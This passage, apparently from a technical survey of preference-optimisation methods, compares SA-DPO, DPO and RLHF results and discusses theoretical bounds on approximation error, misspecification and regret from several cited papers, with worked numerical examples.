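| Llama-3-8B, on the most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on dissimilar pairs | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on similar pairs | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target margin met | 58.0 | 63.0 | 72.3 |

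The improvements are consistent and mostly small. SA-DPO's responses also won 58.5% of comparisons with DPO's on 200 prompts, according to an automatic judge.

The last row of the table reports the results of three training runs, one of which used a loss with no margin. Mohri and Zhong take this row as an estimate of the margin approximation gap, but that gap depends on what the best member of the class could do. SA-DPO also sets lower margins for similar pairs, so if it was measured against those margins, part of its lead comes from having lower targets.

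A test on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses fits the theory less well than the paper suggests. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which the paper attributes to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for synonyms. But ordinary DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO pushed the responses further apart than DPO did. The difference was 6.3 for SA-DPO, which implies a 99.8% preference, and 1.7 for DPO, which implies 85%. If people can hardly tell the responses apart, the true preference is close to 50%, so DPO's estimate was more accurate.

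In another experiment, a small adapter had to satisfy a margin of 1 on human-labelled dialogues. Ranking accuracy reached 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic hinge. Mohri and Zhong had predicted this order, because losses that grow faster for large errors have tighter bounds when the range of scores is limited. But 99.7% is implausibly high for fresh human labels, so the adapter trained with the cubic hinge had probably memorised individual votes.

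### When no reward in the class is exactly right

Ranking bounds say nothing about how good the policy's responses are. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the shortfall in average true reward, compared with the policy that has the highest reward of all. Their rewards are weighted sums of d_R features, and their policies have log-probabilities that are weighted sums of d_P features, up to normalisation. The true reward lies outside the class, but some member is within ε_app of it for every prompt and response. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms in the other terms, the shortfall is at most

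- for RLHF, βK + Λ_R √(d_R/n) + 2ε_app;
- for DPO, βK + Λ_P d_P/(βn) + the smaller of 2ε_app and βD.

K is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference, and βK accounts for the reward lost to regularisation. The middle terms are sampling error. Each Λ is large when the comparisons give little information about some combination of features. RLHF's middle term also includes a factor, not shown, for the flatness of the logistic function, which rises from about 10 to about 22,000 as the limit on the size of the reward weights goes from 1 to 5. DPO's middle term grows as β shrinks. With 1,000 features, 100,000 comparisons and Λ_P = 1, it is 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01.

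The term 2ε_app comes from using a slightly wrong reward to compare two policies. The reward can undervalue the better policy by ε_app and overvalue the other by the same amount. More data doesn't reduce this term.

This argument works if ε_app is the error of the reward that training converges to. The definition by Nika and colleagues requires only that the class contain a good approximation, which maximum likelihood may not find. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards 0.45, 0.50 and 0, and the reward model multiplies a weight by a single feature, whose values are 1, 0.9 and 0. A weight of 0.5 gives rewards of 0.50, 0.45 and 0, so ε_app is at most 0.05. But if annotators compare only the first two responses, they slightly prefer the second, while a positive weight favours the first. The model's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, which rules out a negative weight, so the best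 fit is a weight of zero.

All three responses then get the same reward, and RLHF returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform, its average reward is 0.32, a shortfall of 0.18. At β = 0.01 with unlimited data, the bound would be 0.11. The compared responses differ by only 0.1 in the feature, so a small error in their reward difference corresponds to a large change in the weight, which also changes the third response's reward. Λ_R measures this weakness, which here amplifies the approximation error as well as the sampling error.

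In DPO's last term, D is the KL divergence from the best policy in the class to π*. Nika and colleagues assume that the policy class contains π*, which, taken literally, makes D zero. A limited reward class then does not make DPO worse, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for exact optimisation.

If the class lacks π*, Nika and colleagues advise shrinking β in proportion to 1/√n, so that βD vanishes as data accumulate. They note that this requires D to stay bounded, and it may not. Under the KL-regularised objective, the best policy in the class falls short of π* by exactly βD. In the running example with a uniform reference and a class in which A and C always have equal probability, every policy has the same average reward, log 2, so the uniform policy is the best at any β. Its shortfall is 0.15 at β = 1 and 0.58 at β = 0.1, and approaches 0.69 as β goes to zero. DPO may not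 even find the best policy in such a class, because its projection of the reward depends on which pairs annotators compared, as Gopalan and colleagues showed.

### Regret when the model is wrong

A different kind of bound covers learners that collect data as they go. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that answers one prompt in each of T rounds and observes a noisy reward for its response. Regret is the total shortfall in the KL-regularised objective over all rounds. The learner fits a reward function by least squares, raises its estimates where the data leave room for doubt, and uses the KL-regularised optimum for the result. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in a class of N functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is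 at most of order

(1/β)(d log(NT/δ) + Tζ²).

The number d measures how often functions that agreed on the earlier data can still disagree on a new response. If d grows slowly, the first term becomes negligible per round. The second term adds about ζ²/β in every round and disappears only if the class contains the true reward.

The error is squared here, whereas Nika and colleagues' bound is linear in it. The square arises because the KL-regularised objective is smooth around its optimum, so a small change in the policy lowers the objective only to second order. If the reward is wrong by at most ζ everywhere, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most ζ²/(2β), and also by at most 2ζ. For ζ = 0.01, the linear bound is 0.02, while the squared bound is 0.0005 at β = 0.1 and 0.05 at β = 0.001. Reducing β therefore amplifies the approximation error in the squared bound, which is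 tighter than the linear one only when ζ < 4β.

When the learner makes H decisions in a row, the permanent shortfall becomes (1/β)H³ζ² per episode, where ζ is now the error in predicting the value of each step. If each token counts as a decision, H³ is a million for a 100-token response, so ζ must be 1,000 times smaller than for a single decision to keep the shortfall the same. Hong and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce this dependence on length.

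The learner also has to know ζ, because the algorithm adds it to its estimates. If ζ is unknown, the paper suggests running several copies of the algorithm with different guesses. It leaves preference feedback and occasional enormous reward errors to future work.

A small excess preference loss limits only an average over labelled pairs. It therefore does not bound ε_app or ζ, which are worst-case errors over every possible response.

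### The missing proof for approximate realizability

Kallus describes what a theorem would need when the policy class only nearly contains the optimum and the function linking rewards to preferences is unknown. The preferences still depend on a single reward difference, but no policy in the class gives the correct difference. Each of the paper's three methods would then approach the policy that best fits that method's criterion, so the methods may approach different policies.

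Kallus expects the error to split into the distance between the learned policy and this best fit, which shrinks with more data, and the distance between the best fit and the optimum, which doesn't. The second distance is hard to bound because even if a class contains a policy very close to the optimum, training may select another that fits the preferences slightly better but produces worse responses. Ruling this out would require proving that the training criterion gets worse in proportion to a policy's distance from the optimum. Without such a condition, the criterion may be nearly flat or have several best fits that are far apart.

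Even with exact realizability, a small excess loss is less informative when the link is unknown. When Kallus's ranking method uses a smooth loss, an excess of ε guarantees a ranking error within about √ε of the best possible, and an error of at most about ε^(1/4) in the policy's reward differences. Ignoring constants, an excess of 0.0001 limits the error in reward differences to 0.1, and halving that limit requires an excess 16 times smaller. These are worst-case bounds, and Kallus notes that the rate can improve when few comparisons are close to ties.
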